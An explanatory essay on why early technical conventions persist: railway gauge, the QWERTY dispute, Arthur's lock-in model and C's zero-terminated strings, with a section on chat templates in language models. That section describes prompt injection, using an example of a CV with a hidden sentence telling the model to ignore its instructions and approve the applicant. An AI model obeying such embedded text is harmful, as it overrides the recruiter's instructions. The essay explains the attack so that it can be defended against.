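# Early technical conventions that became permanent, and which AI conventions might

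## What it means for a technical convention to lock in

A technical convention is a choice that many parties follow so that their systems work together, whether or not a standards body has written it down. The order of the letters on a keyboard and the length of an internet address are both conventions. Engineers often make these choices early, when a technology has few users and nobody can tell what it will become, and some remain in place decades after the conditions that prompted them have gone.

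Several well-known early computing conventions are still in use. Programs in the language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero stored in the text itself, and email began without any check on the sender's name. Both choices became lasting security problems. Much of the internet still runs on 32-bit addresses, which allow for about 4.3 billion machines, too few for the internet's growth. Most people who type in English use QWERTY, a layout from the typewriters of the 1870s that is at worst a little slow. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have since brought their own conventions for splitting text into units, marking who is speaking, ranking instructions and letting a model call other software. Most of these are only a few years old. Judging which might last requires understanding the economics of why conventions persist and the mechanics of how a chat model takes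 in text.

### Railway gauge

The gauge of a railway is the width between its rails. On over half of the world's routes it is 4 feet 8½ inches (1,435 mm), which Puffert, an economic historian, traces to a group of coal mines near Newcastle in England. The engineer George Stephenson had worked with the horse-drawn tramways there, and he kept their gauge for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines in Britain, continental Europe and North America. A rival team had bid for the contract with a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. Puffert argues that if that team had won, the later history of gauge would have been different, perhaps very different. Engineers have usually favoured a broader gauge than Stephenson's.

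Economists call this path dependence, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the merits of the options. The old width has outlasted all the track and rolling stock of the 1830s because wheels have to fit rails. A railway almost never replaces all its track and wagons at once, so each new part has to match old parts that still have years of use left. A railway also gains from sharing a gauge with the lines it connects to, and the more of them there are, the more it gains. This is a case of increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled this process mathematically in the 1980s.

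A convention's installed base is everything already built to follow it. Switching costs are what a party must spend to leave it. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) finds that these costs arise whenever a buyer has made an investment specific to one seller and would have to repeat it for another. With a convention, the investment is specific to the shared practice. Klemperer also notes that when people adopt one after another, early adopters' preferences count for more than later adopters', because early choices change which options are worth choosing later.

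A convention is locked in when it persists because each party would lose by changing it alone, even if all would gain by changing together. In an invented example, two connecting railways would each gain 5 from a broader gauge and pay 3 to convert. If both convert, each ends up 2 better off. A railway that converts alone also gains 5 and pays 3, but it loses through traffic worth 6, which leaves it 4 worse off. So neither moves first. If conversion cost 7 instead of 3, neither would convert because each would lose even if they moved together. The two situations look alike from outside, but only the first calls for better coordination. According to Puffert, the standard gauge is closer to the second, because many railway engineers would choose a broader gauge if they were starting afresh but do not think the gain is worth the cost of conversion.

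That balance can shift even when the change gets no cheaper, as it did in Finland when the government began to count a different kind of harm. Finland's track, a legacy of the Russian Empire, is 90 mm wider than the gauge in most of Europe. Trackopedia's *Change of gauge judged not cost effective* summarises an April 2023 report from the Finnish transport ministry, which concluded that moving to the European gauge would not be cost-effective on transport grounds alone but left security of supply for separate assessment. Two years later the government proposed €20 million to plan a European-gauge line from the Swedish border. Finland's Ministry of Transport and Communications, in *Spending limits session makes historic decision to launch Rail Nordica planning project* (2025), justified the project largely by military mobility and security of supply, and estimated that building as far as the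 city of Oulu would cost more than €1.5 billion. Saarela (2026), in *Rail Nordican edistäminen pääsee hyvin alkuun*, reported that a further decision in September 2026, worth €46 million, allowed planning to start on the stretches to Oulu and Rovaniemi, with a line possible in the 2030s if all goes well.

### Why a convention lasts

Age alone doesn't show that a convention is bad or that choosing it was a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, a 1995 critique of the more dramatic claims about lock-in, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished cases that people tend to confuse. They illustrated the differences by telling the story of the contest between two home video formats, VHS and Beta, in different ways.

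Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence, which hypothetical versions of the contest between VHS and Beta can illustrate. In the first degree, the formats were equally good, and VHS won by chance and stayed because everyone had it. Nobody lost anything, because the convention is as good as any other. In the second degree, Beta was better, but this became clear only after most households had bought VHS machines. People may regret the choice, but it was sensible given what they knew, and switching now costs too much. In the third degree, buyers had enough information at the outset to see that Beta was better, and the market still settled on VHS. Only this version involves an avoidable mistake. The third degree also includes any case where switching today would bring more than it costs but still does not happen. Liebowitz and Margolis did not think Beta was in fact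 superior.

They doubted that anyone had documented a real example of an avoidable mistake that lasted. The best candidate in Puffert's survey is the small coal wagon of British railways, which the economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking in 1915. According to Puffert's summary, the historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and given society a return of about 24 percent a year on the investment. The small wagons nonetheless survived until Britain nationalised its railways and mines after the Second World War. Collieries and other traders owned many of them, the rules required the railways to haul them or pay compensation, and the savings would come only once a large share of the old wagons had been replaced.

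Whether this counts as avoidable depends on what one includes in the cost of change. Liebowitz and Margolis count the effort of getting hundreds of owners to agree as a cost like any other, and conclude that if it exceeds the benefit, no better outcome was available. Puffert replies that only the property rules made the effort so large, and that a remedy came quickly once they changed. Scott did not work out what changing the rules earlier would have cost, so the dispute remains unresolved. Puffert seems right on the practical point, because costs that come from rules and ownership can fall very quickly, unlike the cost of replacing physical infrastructure.

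The distinction also affects what evidence to look for. Showing that a convention lasts because change is expensive requires estimates of the expense. If the claim is that its designers passed over something better, the evidence has to cover what they knew at the time, which is hard to judge in hindsight. The small wagons, for example, were a reasonable choice in the mid-nineteenth century.

### What a chat model reads

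A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are units such as words or parts of words, each stored as a number. A program called a tokenizer converts text into tokens using a fixed list, the vocabulary. Given the sequence so far, the model computes how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A chatbot produces its reply by repeating these steps many times.

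Developers add the conversation by convention, since nothing in this procedure involves one. Suppose a shop runs an assistant for its customers. The shop has written a system prompt, the instructions that come before anything the customer types, telling the model to help only with orders. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the model produces a tool call, a structured request for other software to look up the order, and that software returns a line of tracking data. To the shop's programmers, these are separate messages, each with a role. Before the model can use them, a rule called a chat template joins them into one long sequence, using special tokens reserved for structure to mark where each message starts and whose it is. Tool results go in the same way, and Chat Bricks' *Chat Template System Documentation*, the manual of a small software library, lists a format for them beside the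 formats for system, user and assistant messages.

The model learns what the markers mean in training. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on conversations laid out in the chosen format. Both steps adjust the weights, the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Hugging Face, whose software many developers use to run open models, explains in its guide *Templates for Chat Models* that language models, including those tuned for chat, have no built-in special handling for roles. A newer edition, *Chat templates*, describes two chat models built from the same base but with different markers, and warns that either would do drastically worse with the wrong ones. It gives no measurements, but the warning makes sense because each model's weights were fitted to its own format during training.

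### Prompt injection

A model receives instructions and data in one sequence, so it can mistake data for instructions. Prompt injection is text in that data that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a harmless example. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. If the model complies, the candidate has changed the result without needing access to the recruiter's system.

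*LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares this weakness with one in the mid-twentieth-century telephone network, which carried its control signals as tones on the same line as the voices, so a caller who whistled the right note could operate the switches. A signal carried in the same stream as the data it controls is an in-band marker. Sending the commands over a separate channel fixed the problem, but AT&T had to redesign its switches first, and the new system became standard in the 1980s. Schneier finds the same mixture of data and commands behind many flaws in computer security.

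David C accepts that prompt injection resembles SQL injection but thinks the comparison misleads people about the fix. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for, say, a name. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the field's contents separately, because the database handles them differently. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. Developers can mark outside text as data or train a model to prioritize its instructions, and David C expects such measures to reduce the risk but perhaps never remove it. This argument is based on how the models work and doesn't limit how rare the failures might become. But a low failure rate is still not a guarantee, and David C would have designers restrict what a model can do in case it is fooled.

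SQL injection is also relevant to lock-in. Researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, but according to David C, attacks peaked around 2010, when a great many websites already used SQL databases and few had protections against it. It took about a decade of breaches to make safer methods the default.

### Four questions to ask of any convention

Early technical choices usually save something real at the time, such as memory or a month's work, which explains why competent people made them. Stephenson, for example, used a gauge that he knew would work, so he didn't have to find the best one for a new kind of machine.

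How hard a convention is to change depends on how many things rely on it and whether they can be replaced together. Railway gauge was hard to change because track and wagons wore out at different times. An AI developer can release a new model and a new chat template on the same day, so a convention confined to one developer's models should be easier to change than one that thousands of other companies have written into their software.

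Those who can change a convention have more reason to do so when they bear the harm it causes. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, the railways of the American South converted 13,000 miles of track from a gauge of 5 feet to one that matched the rest of the country. They could do it because most of them belonged to a cartel that already coordinated their business, and because they were losing traffic at breaks of gauge, where tracks of different widths met. *The Ties that Bind* (Gross, 2016) uses the cartel's records to compare rail with steamships, which never had to cross a break of gauge. On short routes, rail traffic rose by 175 to 250 percent relative to the ships. Total shipments did not grow because the cartel kept its prices where they were; Gross estimates that shipments would have risen by about 20 percent with competition. The railways therefore kept most of the benefit of the change. The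 motive to change a convention is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, as it does when a flaw in one company's software exposes another company's customers.

Old and new conventions can coexist through a translation layer, which is software at a boundary that converts one convention into another. Railways had mechanical versions. Crews hoisted wagons off one set of wheels and onto another, or loaded them onto carriers built for the other gauge. Some lines laid a third rail, which worked only if the two gauges differed by at least eight inches, and others tried adjustable wheels, which tended to come loose and derail the train. These devices kept freight moving for decades without any line having to change its gauge, but they were slow, costly or unsafe. The jump in rail traffic after the 1886 gauge change gives some idea of how much the mismatched gauges had limited traffic even with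 these devices in use.

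## Increasing returns and the dispute over QWERTY

With increasing returns, an option can win a whole market from a small early lead. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, illustrated this with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers don't care which side they use, but each is better off on the side most others use. Chance puts one side ahead, and the remaining drivers join it. Someone who knew every driver's preferences beforehand couldn't have predicted which side would win. The best-known version of Arthur's mathematical model dates from 1989. Economists have argued since 1990 about whether the QWERTY keyboard, its most famous example, fits the model.

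### Arthur's model

Two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive one at a time. Each person chooses the one with the higher payoff at that moment and keeps it. The payoff is the technology's own value to that person, plus a bonus that grows with the number of people already using it. Half the people naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.

Suppose that a person's own preference is worth as much as 4.5 other users, and that each existing user adds 1 to the payoff. If n_A and n_B are the numbers who have chosen each technology so far, the payoffs are:

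| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Person who prefers A | 4.5 + n_A | n_B |
| Person who prefers B | n_A | 4.5 + n_B |

Only the lead, n_A − n_B, affects anyone's choice. While neither technology is more than 4 ahead, people follow their own taste, and the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. Once A is 5 ahead, even a person who prefers B gets 0.5 more from A and chooses it. Everyone after that chooses A too, so the lead can only grow. Mathematicians call this a random walk between two absorbing barriers, in this case at +5 and −5.

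From an even start, lock-in takes 25 adopters on average, which is the distance to one barrier multiplied by the distance to the other. A's chance of winning from a lead of x is

(x − lower barrier) / (upper barrier − lower barrier).

A lead of 3 therefore gives A a chance of (3 + 5) / (5 + 5), or 80 percent, even if millions of people are still to come.

The calculation changes when one technology is more popular. Let p be the share of arrivals who prefer A, q the share who prefer B, and L and U the lower and upper barriers. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix to a paper on simulation models, gives A's chance in this case as

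(1 − (q/p)^(x − L)) / (1 − (q/p)^(U − L)).

(For the evenly split case, the appendix mistakenly labels B's chance as A's.) If 60 percent of arrivals prefer A, A wins from an even start about 88 percent of the time. In the other 12 percent of cases, too many early arrivals happen to prefer B, and most later users end up with the technology they like less.

That risk is greatest when people care little about which technology they get and a great deal about matching everyone else, because early luck then has the most influence. If preferences were stronger, each worth 9.5 users instead of 4.5, the barriers would be at +10 and −10. An evenly matched contest would then last 100 adopters on average, and the 60 percent favourite would lose less than 2 percent of the time.

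Lock-in also makes the usual remedies less effective. In the worked example, the subsidy needed to bring a person who prefers B back to B is just over 0.5 when A is 5 ahead and just over 45.5 when A is 50 ahead. A government that wants to keep both technologies in use therefore has to act early, when it has the least evidence about which is better.

Arthur's results rest on a simplified model in which nobody can wait or act on a forecast, and no company owns either technology. If the benefit of extra users levels off, the two technologies may share the market indefinitely. Expectations would probably strengthen lock-in, because people who expect a convention to win have a reason to adopt it now. Owners could weaken lock-in, since a company with a better product can cut its price or train users for free. Critics of the QWERTY story emphasize such efforts.

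### How the keyboard got its layout

Christopher Latham Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Pressing a key swung a metal typebar up against the underside of the paper, where the typist couldn't see the result. If a bar stuck near the printing point, every later keystroke printed the same letter, and the typist didn't find out until they lifted the carriage. Sholes began with an alphabetical keyboard and rearranged it over several years to reduce these jams. In 1873 his backer, James Densmore, arranged for the gunmaker Remington to manufacture the machine, and Remington's mechanics made the last changes to the layout.

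Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, went through about 600 letters and other documents from the inventors' circle and found that typing speed was one of the inventors' main concerns, contrary to the popular story that Sholes wanted to slow typists down. By 1877 Sholes was writing about how many words a minute the machine could type and how much difference a delay of a twelfth of a second per letter would make.

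The jams came mainly from neighbouring typebars. The machine had 44 typebars hanging in a circle, 26 of them for letters. The other 18 were too few to separate all the letters, so some letters had to hang side by side. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, counted how often letters on neighbouring typebars would have come up together in Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words. The count was 146 for the QWERTY layout of 1873, or about once every 1,000 words, and 5,599 for an alphabetical layout. Galbraith and Kay give 2,358 for the Dvorak layout, QWERTY's best-known rival. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, repeated the test on Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* with a later Remington and got 158 for QWERTY, 5,099 for Dvorak and 9,649 for the alphabetical layout.

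The alphabetical figures are the more informative comparison because Sholes started from an alphabetical layout. August Dvorak, an education researcher, patented his keyboard with William Dealey in 1936 and arranged it to suit the typist's hands, so there is no reason to expect it to suit the circle of typebars in an 1870s typewriter.

Kay also checked the usual explanation of how Sholes solved the problem, that he separated the most common pairs of letters in English. An alphabetical keyboard would have separated those pairs just as well. QWERTY did better because the letters that remained neighbours, such as F and V, almost never occur together in a word.

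Galbraith and Kay argue that Sholes knew this rule and kept it secret. His 1878 patent includes a drawing of the layout but does not claim it, and a claim would have revealed the rule to competitors. The count makes it hard to believe that the layout was an accident, although years of moving whichever letters jammed could have produced much the same result without any rule. The evidence for secrecy is weaker. The partners' letters hardly mention the layout, which Galbraith and Kay take as a sign that they were guarding it, but they may have thought it unimportant. In November 1872 Densmore wrote that the new keyboard made "little or no difference" to him once he got used to it, though he thought it better for all the machines to be alike.

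### David's account of lock-in

Even if QWERTY suited the typewriter of 1873, it could still have been a poor layout to keep. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) points out that QWERTY had only a slight lead at the start of the 1880s, when perhaps 5,000 machines in the United States used it. Rival makers were already building typewriters that could not jam in the same way. Two of them, Hammond and Blickensderfer, offered an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of these rival designs began to offer QWERTY as well.

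David attributes the change to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which teachers adapted to the Remington keyboard from the beginning. A typewriter became more valuable to an office if trained typists could use it, and typists' training became more valuable if many offices had machines with the layout they had learned. Each new QWERTY typist or machine made the layout a slightly better choice for the next person, as in Arthur's model.

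Manufacturers could also rearrange their keys cheaply, whereas typists who switched layouts had to give up a skill that had taken months to learn, so the manufacturers adapted to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David concluded that competition had pushed the industry too early into "standardization on the wrong system."

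### How much better is Dvorak?

As evidence that QWERTY was the wrong system, David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s. According to these experiments, faster typing on the Dvorak keyboard would repay the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior and judged it about as good as any alternative. They retold the argument for general readers in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), where they describe how they eventually found the Navy's 1944 report, held by a pro-Dvorak organisation in Vermont.

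The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak keyboards for two hours a day. After 83 hours their average speed had risen from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Another group of 18 typists started at 29 words a minute and improved by 28 percent after further training on QWERTY. The report doesn't explain how the Navy chose either group, and it gives test scores for intelligence and dexterity only for the Dvorak group.

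It also measured the groups differently. For Dvorak it compared the first typing test with the last, but for QWERTY it compared the averages of the first four and last four tests, which hides some of the improvement. Reason reports that averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half, so the real gain was probably nearer 50 percent than 28. Dvorak still comes out ahead, but differences between the groups could explain the margin. August Dvorak, who held the patent, ran the experiment as a naval officer.

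Earle Strong's 1956 study had better controls. The US General Services Administration commissioned it when the government was considering a switch to Dvorak. Strong retrained ten government typists on Dvorak for four hours a day, and they needed well over 25 days to get back to their old QWERTY speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill. The QWERTY group improved faster, and Strong concluded that the government would never recover the cost of switching.

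With only ten people in each group, Strong's study can't rule out a small advantage for either layout. All the Dvorak typists also had old QWERTY habits to overcome, so the experiment was a good test of whether an office should retrain its staff, but not of which layout a beginner should learn. The evidence supports Liebowitz and Margolis's conclusion about retraining. Their claim that the study implied a higher eventual speed on QWERTY is much less certain.

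Later estimates put Dvorak slightly ahead. *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use* (Norman and Fisher, 1981) reports a gain of 5.4 percent from a computer simulation of a skilled typist's hands. It also reports Kinkead's calculation of 2.6 percent and Card and Moran's calculation of a maximum of 11 percent. Kay reports that three ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis themselves cited gave 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. An advantage of 2 to 6 percent is a reasonable summary, though much of the evidence comes from models of typing and not from people who learned each layout from scratch.

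Norman and Fisher suggest that the gap is so small because QWERTY does well at alternating hands, which makes typing faster, though Dvorak keeps about two thirds of the typing on the home row. They attribute QWERTY's alternation to Sholes's efforts to keep successive letters apart.

### Whether a small advantage should have won

Kay argued in 2011 that an edge of even 2 percent should be enough to win in a competitive market unless something blocks it, so Dvorak's failure to win was evidence of lock-in. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the advantage was never big enough to justify a change. A rough calculation supports them for trained typists. Strong's typists spent at least 100 hours getting back to their old speed. If Dvorak then made them 5 percent faster, they would have to type for 2,000 hours to recover the time, about a year's work for a full-time typist. Someone who types for an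 hour each working day would need eight years.

Beginners don't have to retrain, and Arthur's model is about new arrivals. When offices were full of QWERTY machines, a typist who learned Dvorak would have given up most of the job market for a few percent more speed. Learning QWERTY could therefore have been sensible for every new typist, even if all of them would have been slightly better off starting on Dvorak together. Nobody has measured the total difference.

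David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, objected to sceptics using the market as a test. They asked why a firm with thousands of typists hadn't adopted a better keyboard if one existed. David considered this circular because it assumes that markets correct such failures, which is the point in dispute. He also asked why only one side had to prove the size of the loss, when the sceptics had not shown that it was small. He is right about the circularity, but a claim that the industry chose the wrong system needs evidence that another was better. Without the Navy study, the evidence supports only a modest loss.

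Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Hossain and Morgan looked for lock-in under laboratory conditions in 2009 and found no lasting attachment to an inferior product. This is evidence against the idea that people easily get stuck with a bad option. It is weaker evidence about keyboards, because nobody in a laboratory market has years of typing habits to lose.

The typebar count has not settled the dispute either. In 2011 Kay thought it strongly supported David and Arthur, because it showed that an excellent solution to a temporary problem had outlasted the problem. By 2013 Kay credited QWERTY's success to technical merit rather than historical accident, and in 2025 Galbraith and Kay wanted to remove QWERTY from the debate about path dependence altogether. David had already answered this objection in 1999. He used the term historical accident for a choice that people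 made for reasons unrelated to its later consequences, and such a choice can be deliberate. Sholes was trying to stop typebars from jamming, not to meet the needs of computer users a century later. Galbraith and Kay also cite Puffert, writing in 2024, for the idea that other forces can modify a path after it has begun, which leaves room within path dependence for clever inventors and business strategy.

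Part of the disagreement is political. Kay notes that Arthur wrote in 2013 that QWERTY had become the focus of a proxy war over the role of government in the economy. Governments have a stronger case for choosing standards if markets often settle on bad ones, so economists on both sides have had reason to care about a difference of a few percent in typing speed.

### Habit

Anyone can now change a keyboard's layout in software, but switching still takes as much retraining as ever, and retraining was the obstacle David identified. Liebowitz and Margolis, like Galbraith and Kay, nevertheless treat the small number of people who switch as evidence that QWERTY is good enough.

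An experiment by Norman and Fisher suggests how strong the habit is. Twelve students who could type no more than 25 words a minute typed for ten minutes on each of several keyboards. They averaged 388 and 373 letters on two alphabetical layouts, 357 on a random one and 648 on QWERTY. The comparison is loose because the QWERTY session always came first and used different equipment. Still, a little familiarity mattered far more than the arrangement of the keys. Students who barely knew QWERTY typed about 67 percent faster on it than on the better alphabetical layout, while the simulation of skilled typing put alphabetical layouts only 2 to 9 percent behind QWERTY.

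Manufacturers did change the layout in places where fewer people had learned it. German keyboards swap Y and Z, and French ones move several letters. Kay argues that these changes kept letter pairs that are rare in each language side by side on the typebars. According to Galbraith and Kay, the Adler typewriter still had a QWERTY keyboard in France in 1901 but had switched to the French AZERTY layout by 1911. These national layouts have also lasted over a century.

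QWERTY is therefore good evidence that trained habit can preserve a convention long after its original purpose has gone, but not that this causes a large loss. The loss also falls on the typist, who can avoid it by learning another layout without waiting for anyone else to change, and a slightly slower keyboard does not make a computer easier to attack.

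## Null-terminated strings: an end marker stored inside the data

Programmers call a piece of text in a computer's memory a string. Memory is a long row of bytes, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and an English letter takes up one byte. Nothing in the row shows where one string ends and the next item begins, so every programming language needs a convention for it. The language C, which was developed alongside the Unix operating system in the early 1970s, puts a byte with the value zero after the last letter. This convention has contributed to decades of security flaws, though it is hard to say how much, because other weaknesses in C cause much of the same damage.

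### Two ways to store a word

The main alternative is to store the length in front of the text, as many versions of the language Pascal do. Marlinspike (2009), in *Null Prefix Attacks Against SSL/TLS Certificates*, wrote out the word DATA both ways. In hexadecimal, the base-16 notation that programmers use for bytes, the two versions are:

| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 | Byte 4 | Byte 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
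| Length first | 04 (length) | 44 (D) | 41 (A) | 54 (T) | 41 (A) |
| Zero at the end | 44 (D) | 41 (A) | 54 (T) | 41 (A) | 00 (end) |

A program using the length-first version reads the 4 and takes the next four bytes as the text. A C program starts at the D and keeps reading until it reaches a zero.

The zero is an in-band marker, like the tones that controlled the old telephone network. The designer of such a marker has to decide what happens when its value appears in the data. The designer can forbid the value there, or require escaping, in which programs put another code before the value to show that it is ordinary data. Recording the boundary outside the data, for example as a length, avoids the problem.

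A C string can't contain a zero byte, because that byte marks the end of the string. This doesn't affect English text, since no letter or punctuation mark has the value zero and the digit 0 is stored as 48. But a C string can't hold a photograph or other data in which zero bytes occur freely, and the rule works only if every program that handles the text enforces it. Role markers in AI chat models raise the same problem.

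### Copying "password" into eight bytes

Suppose a program sets aside eight bytes of memory, called a buffer, and a user types "password". The word's eight letters fit, but the terminating zero needs a ninth byte. C's basic copying function, strcpy, receives only the addresses of the text and the buffer, and it copies bytes until it has copied a zero. The letters fill the buffer, and the zero overwrites the next byte, which belongs to something else. If that byte held a count of failed logins, the copy would reset the count to zero.

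Updating the neighbouring data can also damage the string. When the program next records a failed login, it replaces the zero with a 1, which removes the string's terminator. If the program then displays the password, it will show the eight letters followed by whatever comes after them in memory, up to the next zero. That could include another user's data.

A longer text would overwrite more of the memory beyond the buffer, which often includes the address where the program will resume after finishing its current task. An attacker who can change that address may be able to take control of the program. Writing past the end of a buffer is called a buffer overflow. The C function `gets` was especially dangerous because it read a line of input into a buffer without letting the programmer specify the buffer's size.

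### Certificates with a zero in the name

A zero byte can also cause harm without an overflow if two programs use different conventions to read the same text. In July 2009 Marlinspike described such a case in the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Another researcher, Dan Kaminsky, had found it independently.

A certificate authority issues a website's certificate after checking that the applicant controls the domain named in it. Certificates store the name with its length, so a zero byte in a name is a character like any other. But most browsers compared names with C's string functions, which stop at a zero byte. Mozilla's *Compromise of SSL-protected communication* (2009) explains that when a name contained a zero byte, most authorities checked who owned the domain after it, while most browsers used the part before it, which nobody had checked.

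An attacker who had such a certificate and could intercept a user's traffic could pose as a bank without triggering a warning. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated the flaw critical and noted that an attacker could have used it to send out malicious Firefox updates. Softpedia's *Researcher Spoofs the Entire Web with Wildcard SSL Certificate* quotes Marlinspike as saying that almost everyone who had tried to implement this security protocol had made the same mistake. According to LinuxSecurity's *SSL trick certificate published*, another researcher later released a certificate that vulnerable browsers accepted for any site.

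Edge (2009), in *SSL flaws revealed at Black Hat*, faulted both the certificate authorities, which had no good reason to issue certificates for names containing a zero byte, and the browsers, which should have used the name's length stored in the certificate. Browser makers could fix the flaw with an ordinary software update because they only had to change how their own programs read the name, and didn't need anyone else to give up C strings.

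### Why C uses a terminator

*The Most Expensive One-byte Mistake* (Kamp, 2011) is the best-known attack on the convention. Kamp, a developer of the FreeBSD operating system, nominated it as the most expensive mistake anyone in computing had made on purpose. He found no record of the decision, but guessed that C's designers wanted to save a byte per string on a machine with little memory. However, as the two versions of DATA show, a one-byte length takes as much room as a terminator, so the terminator saves space only if the length would take two bytes or more.

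C's creator had published an explanation 18 years earlier, in *The Development of the C Language* (Ritchie, 1993). C grew out of B, which Ken Thompson had written at Bell Labs, and B grew out of BCPL. BCPL stored a count of a string's characters in its first byte. B replaced the count with an end marker, partly because a count of 8 or 9 bits limited a string to 255 or 511 characters, and partly because keeping the count up to date had proved less convenient than using a terminator.

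B marked the end of a string with a special character, written *e. It is less clear why C used zero. In *origin of null-terminated strings*, a mailing-list discussion among Unix veterans, McIlroy (2022), who worked with Thompson at the time, suggested that zero came from its use as padding, and Thompson (2022) agreed. Zero already had that role in the 1965 proposal for ASCII, the standard code for letters. McIlroy called it an urban legend that C copied the zero-terminated ASCIZ format from the PDP-7, the computer on which Unix began, since C did not exist on that machine. Thompson said he had never heard of ASCIZ.

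The format nonetheless predates the C language. Budne (2022) found it in a May 1965 manual from DEC, which made the PDP computers. Chiappa (2022) found that it reached the PDP-11, the machine for which Ritchie developed C, between 1970 and 1972. The idea could have reached Bell Labs from DEC without Thompson noticing, but nobody in the discussion produced evidence that it did.

Some of Kamp's readers defended the choice. One had been frustrated for years by the 255-character limit in early versions of Pascal. Another pointed out that computers of the period differed in the size of a byte and the order in which they stored the bytes of a large number, so a stored length would have caused trouble whenever strings moved between machines. This reader suspected that people would now be complaining about the length format instead. That seems plausible. If C's designers had stored the length in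 a single byte, the resulting limit could have become as awkward as the 32-bit internet address.

Kamp did not blame the designers either. He wrote that they could not have foreseen the consequences and that, as far as he knew, at least 15 years passed before anyone understood why the choice was bad. In the terms Liebowitz and Margolis used for video formats, this would be second-degree path dependence, a sensible decision that people later had reason to regret.

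### How the convention spread beyond C

C has no separate type for strings. Ritchie describes them as ordinary arrays (rows of items of the same kind) that by convention end with a zero. This design made the language simpler to describe and to translate into machine instructions, and Ritchie still thought in 1993 that it worked well. It also left programmers free to store a length instead, and many have written libraries that do.

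Programmers could not easily change the operating system. Thompson and Ritchie rewrote the core of Unix in C in the summer of 1973, and a program that asks Unix to open a file has to supply the file's name as a C string. Ritchie considered the success of Unix the most important reason for the success of C. Both spread quickly after the Bell Labs team showed in the late 1970s that it could move Unix to other manufacturers' computers. The committee that completed the first official C standard in 1989 said its aim was to write down existing practice.

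Languages with safer strings, such as Kamp's examples of Java, Python, Ruby and Haskell, therefore still depend on the convention. When a program in any of them opens a file or looks up an internet host name, the software underneath passes the name on as a zero-terminated string. This translation layer can add very little overhead. One of Kamp's readers says that Microsoft's .NET stores the length of each string and also puts a zero after the text, so that it can pass the text to older software unaltered.

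The layer works as long as the text contains no zero byte. Otherwise, the two sides read the name as ending in different places, as the certificate authorities and browsers did in 2009. Python prevents this by raising an error when a program tries to open a file whose name contains a zero byte.

Kamp thought it pointless to propose a replacement, because earlier proposals had failed because existing programs had to keep working. This is strict lock-in, since an operating system that stopped accepting C strings would lose its programs, and a language that stopped producing them could not open a file on existing systems.

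### Costs in hardware and speed

The string instructions in early processors such as the Z-80 and DEC's VAX required a length. As C spread, manufacturers began adding instructions for zero-terminated strings too. Kamp cites a set that IBM added to its large ES/9000 computers in 1992. Designing new instructions is expensive, so IBM's customers must have been using a lot of processor time on such strings. Kamp acknowledges that this does not show they would have used less if strings had been stored with their lengths.

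His argument for this is about copying. A program that knows the length of a text can move four or eight bytes at a time. Without the length, it has to check for the zero as it copies, and reading in larger blocks risks running past the end of the string into memory the program isn't allowed to access, which would crash it. Modern C libraries do read in blocks, with careful programming to avoid the crash, so the slowdown is now smaller.

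Programs still have to search for the end of a string, which Ritchie listed among the design's drawbacks. If a program builds a text of 10,000 letters by adding 1,000 pieces of ten letters each, and searches for the end before each addition, it will read about 5 million bytes just to find where to write. With a stored length, it would look up 1,000 numbers instead.

Kamp gives no figures for these costs, so his claim that the mistake was the most expensive is a judgement. Much of his case rests on security problems, and the terminator is only one cause of those.

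### How much of the harm comes from the terminator

We can separate the causes by imagining C with length-first strings and no other change. "Password" would still take nine bytes, one for the length and eight for the letters. A copying function that wasn't given the buffer's size would still write the ninth byte past the end of an eight-byte buffer.

To prevent this, a program has to do a bounds check, which compares the size of the text with the size of the buffer. C does not do this automatically, and its treatment of arrays makes the check awkward to add. Ritchie explains that C generally converts an array's name in an expression into the address of the array's first item. A function that receives only this address cannot find out how large the buffer is. Storing the length of the text would have supplied the size of the text, but not the size of the buffer.

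A recent flaw shows that overflows can happen without a terminator. CIRCL's *CWE-787*, a listing from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, includes an August 2026 flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The program requested the length of a decrypted key, which is not a string, received a value that was too small, and wrote eight bytes past the end of the buffer.

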